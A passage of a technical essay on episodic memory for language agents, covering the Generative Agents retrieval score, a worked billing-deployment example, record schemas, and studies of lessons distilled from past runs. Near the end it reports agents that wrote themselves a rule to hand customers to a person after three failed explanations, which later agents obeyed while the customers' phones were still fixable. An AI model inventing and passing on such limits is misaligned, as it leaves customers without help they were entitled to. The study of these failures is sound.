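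A character's history grew too long for that model's context window, and summarising it to fit gave bland results. Working from a summary, Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, said she was passionate about event collaborations and keeping the café clean and organised. When the program selected a few relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party.

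The memory stream is therefore a complete list, and the difficulty is choosing from it. Each entry has a sentence in plain English, its creation time and the time the program last retrieved it. Typical entries are "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". A character's own actions, plans and biography go into the list in the same form as other characters' actions. The program splits the biography into separate entries before the simulation starts.

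### The three scores

When a character has to decide something, the program scores the entries against a query, which is text describing what the character needs to know. For example, when John Lin sees his son Eddy out for a walk, the program writes one query about John's relationship with Eddy and another about what Eddy is doing.

An entry's recency is 0.995 to the power of h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved it. Recency therefore halves about every 138 game hours, or nearly six game days. Each retrieval resets h to zero, so an old event that the program retrieves often keeps a high recency score.

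The importance score separates mundane events from memorable ones. When the program creates an entry, it prompts the language model to rate the event's "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10, giving brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning up the room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the entry and the embedding of the query.

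These raw numbers cover different ranges, so the program rescales each component to run from 0 to 1 across the entries it is comparing, and then adds the three:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

score = rescaled recency + rescaled importance + rescaled relevance

The general formula multiplies recency, importance and relevance each by a weight, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program copies as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit.

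Rescaling can magnify small differences. The simulation lasted two game days, so no entry's raw recency could fall much below 0.995 to the power of 48, or about 0.79. After rescaling, the least recent entry gets 0 and the most recent gets 1, so a gap of two days counts as much as the gap between the least and most relevant entries.

### Reflection

A character with only raw observations generalises badly. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often, although they only saw each other in passing. Park and colleagues added a process called reflection to improve generalisation.

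The program adds up the importance ratings of a character's latest events and starts to reflect when the sum exceeds 150. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, and so would 76 events rated 2. In practice this happened two or three times per game day. The program then works through these steps:

1. It shows the model the character's 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they can answer.
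2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves entries from the whole stream.
3. It asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the entries that support it.
4. It stores each insight as a new entry, with pointers to the entries the model cited.

One reflection was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections available, he chose to spend an hour with Maria, who also does research. Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so the entries form a tree with observations at the bottom.

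The pointers mean the stream is not completely flat, but they link conclusions to their evidence, not actions to their results. The scoring formula does not use the pointers, so a reflection that ranks high does not bring its evidence into the prompt. Reflections also may not rank high often. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in agents with memory, included a memory of this type and found that retrieval mostly returned the original observations.

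### What the interviews measured

At the end of the two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters, using five questions in each of five categories: self-knowledge, memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), plans, reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and reflections. The full architecture and three cut-down versions each generated an answer, and a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life wrote a fifth in the character's voice. Each of 100 evaluators watched the same replay for one character and could read its memory stream. For one question from each category, they then ranked the five answers from most to least believable.

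The researchers turned the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which extend the Elo system for rating chess players to contests with more than two sides.

| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Access to observations added about 4.4 points, reflection 3.0 and planning 1.2. The paper reports an effect size of eight standard deviations between the best and worst versions of the architecture. This is hard to interpret because it is based on TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, not the variation among people's judgements.

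Every version with memory used the same retrieval formula with all three components, so the study shows that memory made the answers more believable, but not that recency or importance added anything to relevance. The study also did not measure whether remembering a task helped a character do it better the next time, which is what most builders of language agents want from episodic memory. The model dates from 2023, and a stronger one might make better use of the same entries.

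Retrieval sometimes failed. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy, but he said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The program had retrieved the entry about his plan but not the one in which he heard about the party, and nothing in the store linked the two.

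For believable characters, though, the flat store works well. Abigail Chen could describe Rajiv and his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had her observations, but denied knowing him without them. Over the two days, news of Isabella's party spread from her to 12 other characters without a user's help, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had heard it. The characters made up only six of their 453 answers about whether they knew another character. The design also takes little work to program, because any event that fits in a sentence can go into the list, and the programmer doesn't have to decide in advance what kinds of questions it will help answer.

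### A deployment example

A software agent needs something different from its memory. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent looks after a company's billing service and keeps a memory stream. About eight days ago a deployment failed because a migration (a change to the structure of the database) timed out. The agent raised the lock timeout (how long a command waits for another to release a table) and reran the migration, and the deployment succeeded. Yesterday another deployment failed, and restarting the service did not help. The agent now searches its memory with the query "billing service deploy fails, database migration times out".

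The store holds five entries, and the agent has not retrieved any of them since writing them. The last four columns show the rescaled components and their sum.

| Entry | Hours old | Importance | Similarity | Recency (0–1) | Importance (0–1) | Relevance (0–1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D "restarted the service, deploy failed again" | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2.10 |
| E "billing team reorganised" | 5 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
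| A "deploy failed, migration timed out" | 200 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| B "raised the lock timeout and re-ran the migration" | 200 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| C "deploy succeeded" | 199 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Entry D has a raw recency of 0.995 to the power of 20, or 0.905. The lowest raw recency in the store is 0.367 and the highest is 0.975, so D's rescaled recency is (0.905 − 0.367) / (0.975 − 0.367) = 0.88.

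If the prompt has room for three entries, the agent reads about a restart that didn't work, a reorganisation of the billing team and the original failure. The action that worked ranks fourth, below the irrelevant reorganisation, and the entry reporting that it worked ranks last.

The score has no term for whether an action succeeded. Relevance measures closeness to the query, so when the query describes a failure, other descriptions of failure rank above an observation such as "Deploy succeeded."

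The link from action to result is also missing, as it was for the coding agent's failed build, so the agent has to infer that the longer timeout made the deployment succeed. A good model would probably infer this correctly from five entries, but it would have a harder time with a few hundred, in which several fixes and successes fall close together.

Importance is also a problem, because the model rates an entry before anyone knows whether it will be useful. When the agent raised the lock timeout, the deployment had not yet succeeded, so a 4 was a reasonable rating for a routine settings change. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens in LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. GPT-4o rated how much each piece of evidence seemed worth keeping without seeing the later question, then rated how useful the same piece was for answering it. Of 1,035 cases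 in which the evidence was critical to the answer, 430 (about 42%) had looked unremarkable in the first rating. The exact share may not carry over to a deployment agent, because one model gave both ratings and the material was conversation, not software work. The problem should still occur there, since a routine action often matters only because of what happens next.

Rescaling also makes each entry's score depend on which other entries are in the comparison. Suppose the store contains another entry, "coffee machine repaired", which is 50 hours old and has importance 3 and similarity 0.05. This irrelevant entry lowers the minimum similarity, which raises the reorganisation's rescaled relevance from 0 to 0.35 and its total to 2.35. The failed restart's total rises only to 2.17, so the reorganisation moves into first place even though it is irrelevant too.

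### What better weights or a longer list would fix

If recency and importance keep a weight of 1, relevance needs a weight of about 5 before the lock timeout ranks above the reorganisation announcement. The top three are then the two failures and the action that worked.

Unless some weights are negative, the lock timeout, which was the action that worked, can never rank above third, because the original failure and the failed restart both score at least as high on all three components. A prompt with room for two entries will never include it. The weights also have to suit other queries, such as what has changed in the billing team this week, for which the agent needs the recent announcement.

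Retrieving four entries would include the action that worked, and retrieving five would also include the success. In a real store, however, hundreds of other entries would have accumulated in the 200 hours since the first failure, many of them recent, so the list might have to be very long to include either one. Park and colleagues warned in 2023 that the full memory stream can distract the model. Larger context windows have made long lists more practical, but a longer list still doesn't show which action led to which result.

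Filtering by relevance deals with the announcement more directly. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selects the 30 emotional memories most similar to the query, then keeps the 10 with the highest emotional salience, so that an intense but unrelated memory cannot dominate. In three test scenarios, it retrieved 9.3 of the 10 memories that the researchers had marked as critical, compared with 5.0 when it ranked by similarity alone. This is weak evidence for the filter, because each scenario had only 36 emotional memories and the filter removed just six. In the deployment example, keeping the four most similar entries would drop the reorganisation, but ranking those four by importance would still put both failures above the action that worked.

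A memory's importance can change with use. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) raises it after an answer that reuses the memory's words. On LoCoMo, this feedback increased the share of needed evidence in the top five results by 1.5 percentage points. The full retrieval method beat plain cosine similarity by 11.9 points, so most of the improvement came from other parts, including keyword matching. Recency had a weight of zero in all the experiments, which is sensible for questions about old conversations but would be a poor choice for a character in Smallville, who has to remember what happened this morning.

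A reflection could state that raising the lock timeout fixes failed migrations, but the agent would not have written one yet, because the five importance ratings in the example add up to 26 and the threshold for reflection is 150. Even after enough further events, the model would have to ask a question that retrieved the right entries. A designer can lower the threshold, but this means more calls to the model and more reflections to rank.

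Tuning can lower the announcement's rank, and using fixed scales instead of rescaling can stop one entry from changing another's score. Neither change supplies the outcome or the missing link, because the store never held them in a form that a formula could use.

### Systems that still use the score

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still used the formula in July 2026, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls it influential across later systems. Many of the clearest examples of its use simulate people, as Smallville did.

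*UXAGENT* (2025) describes simulated shoppers that try out websites so that researchers can find flaws in a usability study before recruiting real participants. Its modules for fast reactions give more weight to recency, and those for slower reasoning to relevance. The system also redefines importance as closeness to the shopper's original goal, which suits a task better than poignancy does. Of 60 simulated shoppers sent to buy a jacket, 45 bought one. The test did not compare this memory with any other, so it does not measure how much the ranking helped.

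*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) applies the three components to simulated travellers in a city. It supplements similarity of meaning with matches on shared keywords and on overlapping places and times. A traveller planning a trip along one road at 8 a.m. can then find memories of that road at that hour, however they are worded. Liu, Li and Ma recommend a decay factor of 0.90 or 0.95 per day. Memories fade at a similar rate in Park and colleagues' simulation, where the factor of 0.995 per hour comes to about 0.89 per day.

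Ready-made software also uses this score. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* defines EpisodicMemory, a class for simulated agents. Despite its name, the class is a flat store that rescales recency, importance and relevance and combines them with weights, as Generative Agents did.

*AURA* (2026), an agent that looks for needs its user has not stated, weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3, and reflects after every 10 observations. It divides importance by 10 and does not rescale across candidates, so adding the coffee machine to the store would not change the other scores. But its formula still ranks the deployment entries badly. If it measures recency in hours and the similarities stay the same, the reorganisation scores 0.71, the failed restart 0.69 and the lock timeout 0.37.

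The most direct test on software work comes from *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), which adapted the score for coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on bug reports from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, with a limit on how much text they could keep in view. One version used the adapted score to choose what to keep, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. Another version kept the newest items. The researchers counted how often an agent repeated a tool call it had already made, a rough sign that it had lost track of something.

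On the eight tasks that every version completed, the adapted score led to 0.375 fewer repeated calls per task than keeping the newest items. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more, so the difference could easily be chance. The adapted score also needed 285 extra model calls to rate importance, and its runs took 67 seconds longer on average. The test therefore found no clear benefit from using the formula in a coding agent, though eight tasks are too few to show that the score is useless. The study did not check whether the agents fixed the bugs, and it tested what an agent keeps in view during one task, not what it recalls from earlier ones.

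Some recent work changes what the score measures. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) notes that the importance rating in Generative Agents never changes in response to outcomes, and proposes counting the successes and failures that follow each retrieval, which is one way to rank by learned utility. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) includes the outcome in the initial score, giving successful actions a higher value than failed ones, and a failure can stay in the store as a warning. This initial scoring only works if the agent records the result together with the action. In the deployment example, "raised the lock timeout and re-ran the migration" and "deploy succeeded" are separate entries, so the rule would not credit the timeout change with the success.

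## What to write down in an action record

A program that stores an action together with its result needs a rule for where one episode ends and the next begins. Soar did not need such a rule because it took a snapshot after every decision.

### Where an episode begins and ends

A whole task is the simplest unit to record. A deployment or a support ticket already has a beginning, an end and a result, so the program can open a record when the task arrives and close it when the task finishes.

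An agent that stores one record per task can retrieve the wrong one when it later looks for similar tasks. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of two bug reports, "Fix Login Button" and "Fix Login Timeout". The titles are nearly the same, but one bug is probably in the interface code and the other in the backend or the database. "Modify Search Bar" looks unrelated to "Fix Login Button", yet both may need the same kind of edit. The paper's system therefore splits each repair into subtasks of four types: analysing, reproducing the bug, editing and verifying. The agent announces when it moves to a new subtask, and the program stores a record of each. At the start of a subtask, the agent fetches the most similar earlier record of the same type.

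Shen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from GitHub. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on the first attempt, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No memory | Whole-task records | Subtask records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 63.5 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

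Whole-task records made almost no difference, while subtask records helped every model. The models date from 2025, and the strongest gained least, so current models may benefit even less. The agent with subtask records also searched its memory several times per bug, one type of record at a time, so some of the gain may come from better retrieval rather than from the size of the record.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PlugMem*, a memory module that developers can attach to different agents, start from single steps and group them afterwards:

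1. For each step, a language model infers the subgoal, meaning the immediate purpose of the action.
2. The program computes an embedding of each subgoal.
3. It takes the cosine similarity between each subgoal and the one before it.
4. Where the similarity falls below a fixed threshold, it starts a new segment.

Suppose the agent had four subgoals in the successful deployment: to deploy the release, to let the migration wait longer for the table, to run the migration again, and to confirm that the deployment worked. Suppose also that the similarities between neighbouring subgoals, which are made up for this example, are 0.45, 0.78 and 0.62. A threshold of 0.4 keeps all four steps in one segment. A threshold of 0.5 separates the failure from the fix. A threshold of 0.7 also separates the fix from the confirmation, so the action and its result are in separate records again.

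The method can also miss a boundary because it only compares each subgoal with the one before it. If each subgoal's embedding is rotated 30 degrees from the last, always in the same direction, every similarity is 0.87 and the program never cuts. After three such steps, the embedding is at 90 degrees to the first, so their similarity is 0.

Memory systems for conversation use other signals. *HiMem* (2026) starts a new episode when the topic changes or when the speaker's intent or mood shifts abruptly. *CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a message to the current scene if it is close to it in at least two of time, place and topic. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) asks a model whether the new messages belong to the current episode, with the instruction "When in doubt, split". That instruction is reasonable for small talk, where a question usually concerns one topic. It is risky for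 a deployment, because the boundary is unclear when the agent gives up on one approach and tries another, and the model would split the episode there.

An agent that handles discrete jobs can treat each job as one episode and mark the subgoals within it. This avoids much of the difficulty of deciding where episodes begin and end. The program can then search by subgoal and still return the action with its result.

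### Which fields to include

The simplest structured record of a task has a goal, a plan, a list of steps and a flag for success or failure. Each step contains an observation, the model's reasoning and the action it took. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) starts with nearly the same record for coding agents, but without a plan, and uses a model to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

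Each field allows the agent to do something later that it otherwise could not:

| Field | What the agent can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Goal | find earlier attempts at similar tasks |
| Plan | reuse a plan, or see where an attempt departed from it |
| Observation | check whether the same conditions hold now |
| Reasoning | see why it chose an action, and whether the reason still applies |
| Action | repeat or avoid the exact command, with its settings |
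| Success flag | tell an example to follow from a warning |

The success flag takes almost no effort to record, and there is some evidence that it matters. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent reads records of past work and writes instructions for other agents. When the same records lacked outcome labels, the agents that used the instructions scored 3.1 percentage points lower on one business benchmark and 0.3 points lower on another, though the second difference is too small to mean much. It also helps to store the source of the verdict, since a test suite or a deployment pipeline is more reliable than a model's assessment of its own work.

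Yang and colleagues write one record per step, with different fields: the observation, the agent's state, the action, a reward and the subgoal. The state is a running summary that a model rewrites after each observation, so a reader can understand step 30 without reading the first 29. The reward is a short written comment on how much the action helped. The state, the subgoal and the reward each take one model call per step, so a 40-step task needs 120 calls before the system has extracted anything reusable.

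The reward helps identify commands that plainly failed. But the model writes it using only the state, the subgoal, the action and the next observation. When the agent raised the lock timeout, the next observation showed only that the database had accepted the new setting. The evidence that this was the right move came one step later, so the reward for raising the timeout would not reflect it.

*MemRL* (2026) describes a record with three fields. The intent is what the agent was trying to do, the experience is the solution or trajectory, and the utility is a number that estimates, from later outcomes, how much retrieving the record helps. Separating intent from experience lets a designer search on a short description and still return a long trajectory. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which adapts this design to another environment, embeds only the intent and formats successful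 and failed experiences differently.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes episodic memory. According to the AWS documentation page *Episodic memory strategy*, the service detects when an episode is complete and turns it into a record with five parts: situation, intent, assessment, justification and reflection. Judging by the names, the assessment probably holds the verdict and the justification the reasons for it. In the background, the service also compares episodes and writes broader reflections, for example on which combinations of tools tend to work for a type of task. It indexes episodes by intent and these broader reflections by use case, so an agent can look up what happened the last time it tried something or what usually works for that kind of task.

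Each episode comes from a single session, so if a deployment fails on Friday and the agent fixes it in a new session on Monday, the service records two episodes. The service creates a record only after determining that the episode is over, and it waits in case the conversation resumes. AWS advises developers to include the results of tool calls in the events they send, because this improves the records. A designer who may need the exact command should also keep the raw events, because the service summarises them.

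None of these schemas has a field for the memories the agent retrieved and "how the agent used or contradicted them". That wording comes from a prompt in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which lists both among the things a model should preserve when condensing a trajectory. Without this field, a program cannot later work out whether a stored record helped or misled the agent.

### The deployment example as two records

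R1 and R2 describe the two deployments from the earlier example using these fields, with made-up details. A database lock lets one program block others from using a table while it works.

| Field | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| When | eight days ago | yesterday |
| Goal | deploy a new release of the billing service | deploy the next release of the billing service |
| Situation | the release migrates the invoices table; the lock timeout is 5 seconds | the same table and the same timeout |
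| Plan | deploy; if something fails, fix it and retry | the same |
| Step 1 | Deployed. The migration gave up after 5 seconds because the nightly revenue report had locked the table. | Deployed. The migration gave up after 5 seconds with the same error. |
| Step 2 | Raised the lock timeout to 60 seconds for this run. Reasoning: the report usually finishes within a minute. Result: the database accepted the setting. | Restarted the billing service. Reasoning: a restart might release the lock. Result: the service came back healthy. |
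| Step 3 | Ran the migration again. It waited 22 seconds for the lock, then finished, and the deployment went through. | Deployed again. The migration gave up after 5 seconds with the same error. |
| Outcome | success, from the deployment pipeline | failure, from the deployment pipeline |
| Cause | the timeout was shorter than the time the report still needed | unknown |
| Memories used | none | none |

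In the flat store, the agent had to infer that the longer timeout made the difference. R1 records that the second run of the migration waited 22 seconds, so it would have failed again with the old limit of 5 seconds. If the record had only the actions and the success flag, the agent could not rule out that the report had finished in the meantime and a plain retry would have worked. R2 also shows that the agent restarted the service yesterday, when it already had a working fix, because it hadn't retrieved any memories.

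### A full trajectory or a lesson drawn from it

A model asked for a one-line lesson from R1 might write "If a migration times out, raise the lock timeout." This lesson is short, easy to retrieve, and would have helped yesterday, but it leaves out most of what made the fix correct.

The lesson omits the condition that made the fix work, which was that another program had locked the table for a short time. If a migration times out because it is rewriting a very large table, a longer lock timeout does nothing. The lesson also omits the amount and scope of the change, which were 60 seconds and one run. In PostgreSQL, later queries on the table can queue behind a migration that is waiting for its lock, so an agent that sets the limit to an hour may stall the whole service. Finally, the lesson doesn't show that it rests on a single case, or which one.

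A better lesson would keep the condition and a link to the record: "If a billing migration fails because a short job has locked the table, raise the lock timeout for that run; 60 seconds worked once (R1)." This is still much shorter than the record, and the agent can open R1 if the new situation looks different.

The harm from leaving a condition out of a record depends on where the agent will use the lesson. After a failed attempt, a Reflexion agent writes a critique, which CoALA classifies as semantic memory, and reads it while retrying the same task. The conditions are mostly unchanged, so leaving them out does little harm.

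*ReasoningBank* (2025) extends the idea to different tasks, and to successes as well as failures. After each task, a model distils the trajectory into a few items, each with a title, a description and a paragraph of advice. The agent retrieves the relevant items when a new task arrives. An item meant for other tasks has to omit the details of the original one, and it can mislead the agent if it leaves out a condition the advice depends on. The whole-task records in Shen and colleagues' table came from a reproduction of ReasoningBank, and they changed results on real bug reports by between −1.1 and +1.6 points.

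Experiments from 2026 that compare full trajectories with lessons drawn from the same experience give results that look contradictory at first.

Kim and colleagues' results favoured lessons. They ran a coding agent on six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to machine-learning research, and made four kinds of memory from the same runs. A "trajectory" recorded the commands and their results, a "workflow" listed a goal and the useful commands, a "summary" described what happened and why, and an "insight" gave general advice in the style of ReasoningBank. When the agent worked on one benchmark, it could retrieve memories only from the other five. The model was GPT-5-mini, and each score is the share of tasks solved within three tries.

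| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.523 |
| Trajectory | 0.534 |
| Workflow | 0.538 |
| Summary | 0.546 |
| Insight | 0.560 |

More general memories worked better, but the differences were small. Agents given insights solved about 13 more tasks out of roughly 490 than agents given trajectories. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, trajectories lowered the score from 0.315 to 0.270, which Kim and colleagues attribute to details that distracted the agent.

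*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On Gaia2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 46.4% with raw trajectories as examples, no better than without them. It did better with distilled rules, even when the rules and trajectories took up the same amount of the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared searching stored text directly with retrieving the facts and procedures that their module had extracted from it. On 149 shopping tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, the agent succeeded on 42.3% with direct search and 52.3% with the extracted knowledge, without human demonstrations. It read about 8,700 tokens of memory per task with direct search and about 260 with the extracted knowledge. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the two systems also searched differently.

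*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that agents can do better with raw trajectories than with lessons written from them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory and on 90% with all the past trajectories in its prompt. Four variants of methods that write lessons from the same trajectories scored between 58% and 85%. But on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with trajectories.

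The paper's most informative test separates two kinds of damage. It gave GPT-5.4 a stream of abstract puzzles and varied only what the model could do to its memory after each one.

| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
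| Keep the raw trajectories | 76.6 |

Turning each episode into a lesson once, without looking at earlier lessons, lowered the score by 6.6 points. Letting the model see and repeatedly rewrite its earlier lessons lowered it by another 26.8 points.

The two groups of results are consistent if we consider how similar the new tasks were to the remembered ones. In the household and puzzle experiments, the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, so an old solution was a good template. The puzzle episodes were also short, containing just a problem and its solution. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the memories always came from a different benchmark, so most of each trajectory was irrelevant to the new task. Our billing agent is in the first situation, since its next failed migration will probably involve the same service and database. A company that wants its deployment agent's experience to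 help a customer service agent is in the second.

The main argument against keeping trajectories is their length. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that the full failed trajectories and reflections from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant questions, came to more than ten times the context window of the model, Qwen3.6-27B. They can't all go in the prompt, but an agent can still keep them all on disk, where storage is cheap, and copy one or two trajectories into the prompt at a time.

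This suggests adding the lesson to the record once and leaving the original trajectory unchanged. Yang and colleagues' system does much of this. It links each extracted fact or procedure to the steps it came from, so the agent can go back to them when the short version is ambiguous. In one of their cases, a user asks how many weddings they attended this year. The extracted facts mention weddings but don't clearly distinguish them, so the system has to return to the original conversations to find that there were three.

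### How lessons from failures go wrong

The experiments so far have mostly drawn on successes, or on a mix of successes and failures. An agent in a new job may have few successes to learn from. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when an agent has none.

Each model worked through tasks that it had already failed three times out of three. The agent started with an empty memory and learned only from the attempts that failed. It never saw the verdict, the correct answer or an explanation. The study used three learning methods. ReasoningBank accumulates lessons, SkillOpt revises one document of instructions, and Evo-Harness builds up guidance in the software around the model. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and four environments: ALFWorld, customer service with a simulated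 user, online shopping and web navigation.

After learning, the agents could solve some of the tasks they had failed, from 3.5% to 15.4% of them on the web navigation sites. On new tasks they mostly did no better than before, and some did worse. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, went from solving seven of 27 new discussion forum tasks (25.9%) to solving two (7.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the shopping environment fell from 31.1 to 23.8. Some improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 in the same environment.

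To find out why, three annotators compared the lessons with the trajectories they came from and found four kinds of error. An update could contain more than one kind, so the rates do not add up to 100%. The last two columns give the range of rates across all 11 combinations of model, method and environment that the annotators reviewed, and across the three with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Error | ReasoningBank, household (%) | ReasoningBank, customer service (%) | All 11 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
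|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 41.3 | 34.0 | 19.7–43.8 | 19.7–31.7 |
| Misattribution | 46.5 | 53.2 | 24.6–53.2 | 24.6–39.0 |
| Distortion | 32.6 | 29.8 | 19.5–35.1 | 19.5–26.2 |
| Harmful guidance | 35.5 | 42.6 | 23.0–43.2 | 23.0–26.8 |

False success means the agent credits something that contributed to the failure. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp and ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised the exhaustive search and recommended finishing one type of container before starting another.

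In misattribution, the agent overlooks the real cause or blames something else. An agent told to open the category "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" in another department. Its lesson was to check the page's labels and filters to confirm the current category. It had already checked them, and the labels had shown that it was in the wrong category.

Distortion happens when a correct observation is stored without the condition that made it true. The shopping site required the agent to click "Back to Search" before a new search. The stored rule was to click it whenever a results page was open, so an agent that obeyed could never open a product. The one-line lesson from R1 has the same fault.

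Harmful guidance is a wrong judgement written as an instruction. After a customer struggled with technical directions, one agent wrote that it should stop after three failed explanations and transfer the customer to a person. Two later agents followed this rule and handed over customers whose phones they could still have fixed. In the second case, the agent had caused the confusion by telling the customer to look for menu items that were really the names of internal diagnostic tools.

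Some of these errors, especially false success, probably occurred because nobody told the agents that they had failed. A reliable success flag in the record would address that cause. But when Zhao and colleagues gave the agent the verdict and details of which requirements it had missed, results on new tasks improved only a little. They also removed every lesson that the annotators had not verified, but in four of five configurations the agent still did no better on new tasks than with no memory. The remaining lessons were true but too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

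### Whether to store failures

In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B improved more on new tasks when it learned only from successful attempts than when it learned only from failed ones, and a mixture usually fell in between. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the successes came from tasks the model already solved every time and the failures from tasks it never solved. Still, a successful trajectory contains a complete sequence of actions that works, whereas a failed one at best rules out a sequence that doesn't.

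An agent should still store its failures. Zhao and colleagues took general lessons from failures and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. The billing agent, however, might restart the service tomorrow as it did yesterday, and a plain record of yesterday's attempt is enough to warn it. The only benefit of failure lessons in the study was a partial recovery of tasks the agent had failed before. The case against generalising from failures is much stronger than the case against storing them.

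The reason is the credit problem. A failed trajectory of 30 steps gets a single verdict, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. R2 is hard to interpret even though it has only three steps. The agent's mistake was not giving the migration more time, so it doesn't appear as a step in R2. A model asked to find the mistake would probably name the restart, since it is the only thing the agent tried, but the restart did no damage. A lesson such as "Do not restart the billing service after a failed deployment" would wrongly blame the restart, and would do harm when a restart is the right fix.

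Researchers have tried several ways to trace a failure to the steps that caused it. Shen and colleagues' system judges each subtask separately, so a failed verification doesn't count against a correct diagnosis. Yang and colleagues reward individual steps, which is finer-grained but cannot capture later effects. Zhao and colleagues let the agent return to the environment after a failure and experiment for up to 20 turns before writing its lesson. This helped somewhat, but turns beyond the first five added little.

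Comparing several attempts at the same task is a more direct approach. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a system in which two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four trajectories and proposes lessons. The first two models review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve. An action that appears in the successful attempts but not in the failed ones is a much better candidate for the cause than anything a model can find by rereading one failure. The method requires four full attempts per task, which is practical in a simulator but usually impossible in production, where an agent would not be allowed to deploy the same release four times.

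A production agent can get part of this benefit from records it already has. R1 and R2 share the table, the error, the 5-second limit and the nightly report, but differ in what the agent did next and how it ended. Together they suggest something neither record could show alone, though two cases don't prove it, which is that a longer timeout works and a restart doesn't when the report has locked the table. A program can pair such records for comparison only if their situation fields match closely enough, which is a practical reason to record settings such as the timeout even when they seem irrelevant.

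Until such a pair exists, the accurate entry for the cause of a failure is "unknown", as in R2. A model that must fill in the field will produce an explanation whether or not the trajectory supports one, and later agents will read it as fact. Whether to filter out poor-quality records is a separate decision, better made once the program has data on what happens when the agent uses them.

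## Which records to retrieve, and when

When the billing agent restarted its service to no effect (R2), it had a record of the fix that had worked a week earlier (R1) but never searched for it. To prevent this, a designer has to decide when the agent searches its memory, what it searches with, and how it ranks the results. Soar's designers faced these decisions long before language agents existed, for a memory that stored symbols instead of text.

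### How Soar finds an episode

Soar's working memory is a graph of small facts, each linking a thing to an attribute and a value, such as "invoices table, locked, yes". According to the *Episodic Memory* chapter of Soar's manual, the architecture automatically copies the whole top level of this graph into a new episode. It can do this at every decision cycle, as Laird describes, but by default it does so only when the agent issues a new action. The copy leaves out whatever the agent has just retrieved, because otherwise episodes would contain nested copies of earlier ones.

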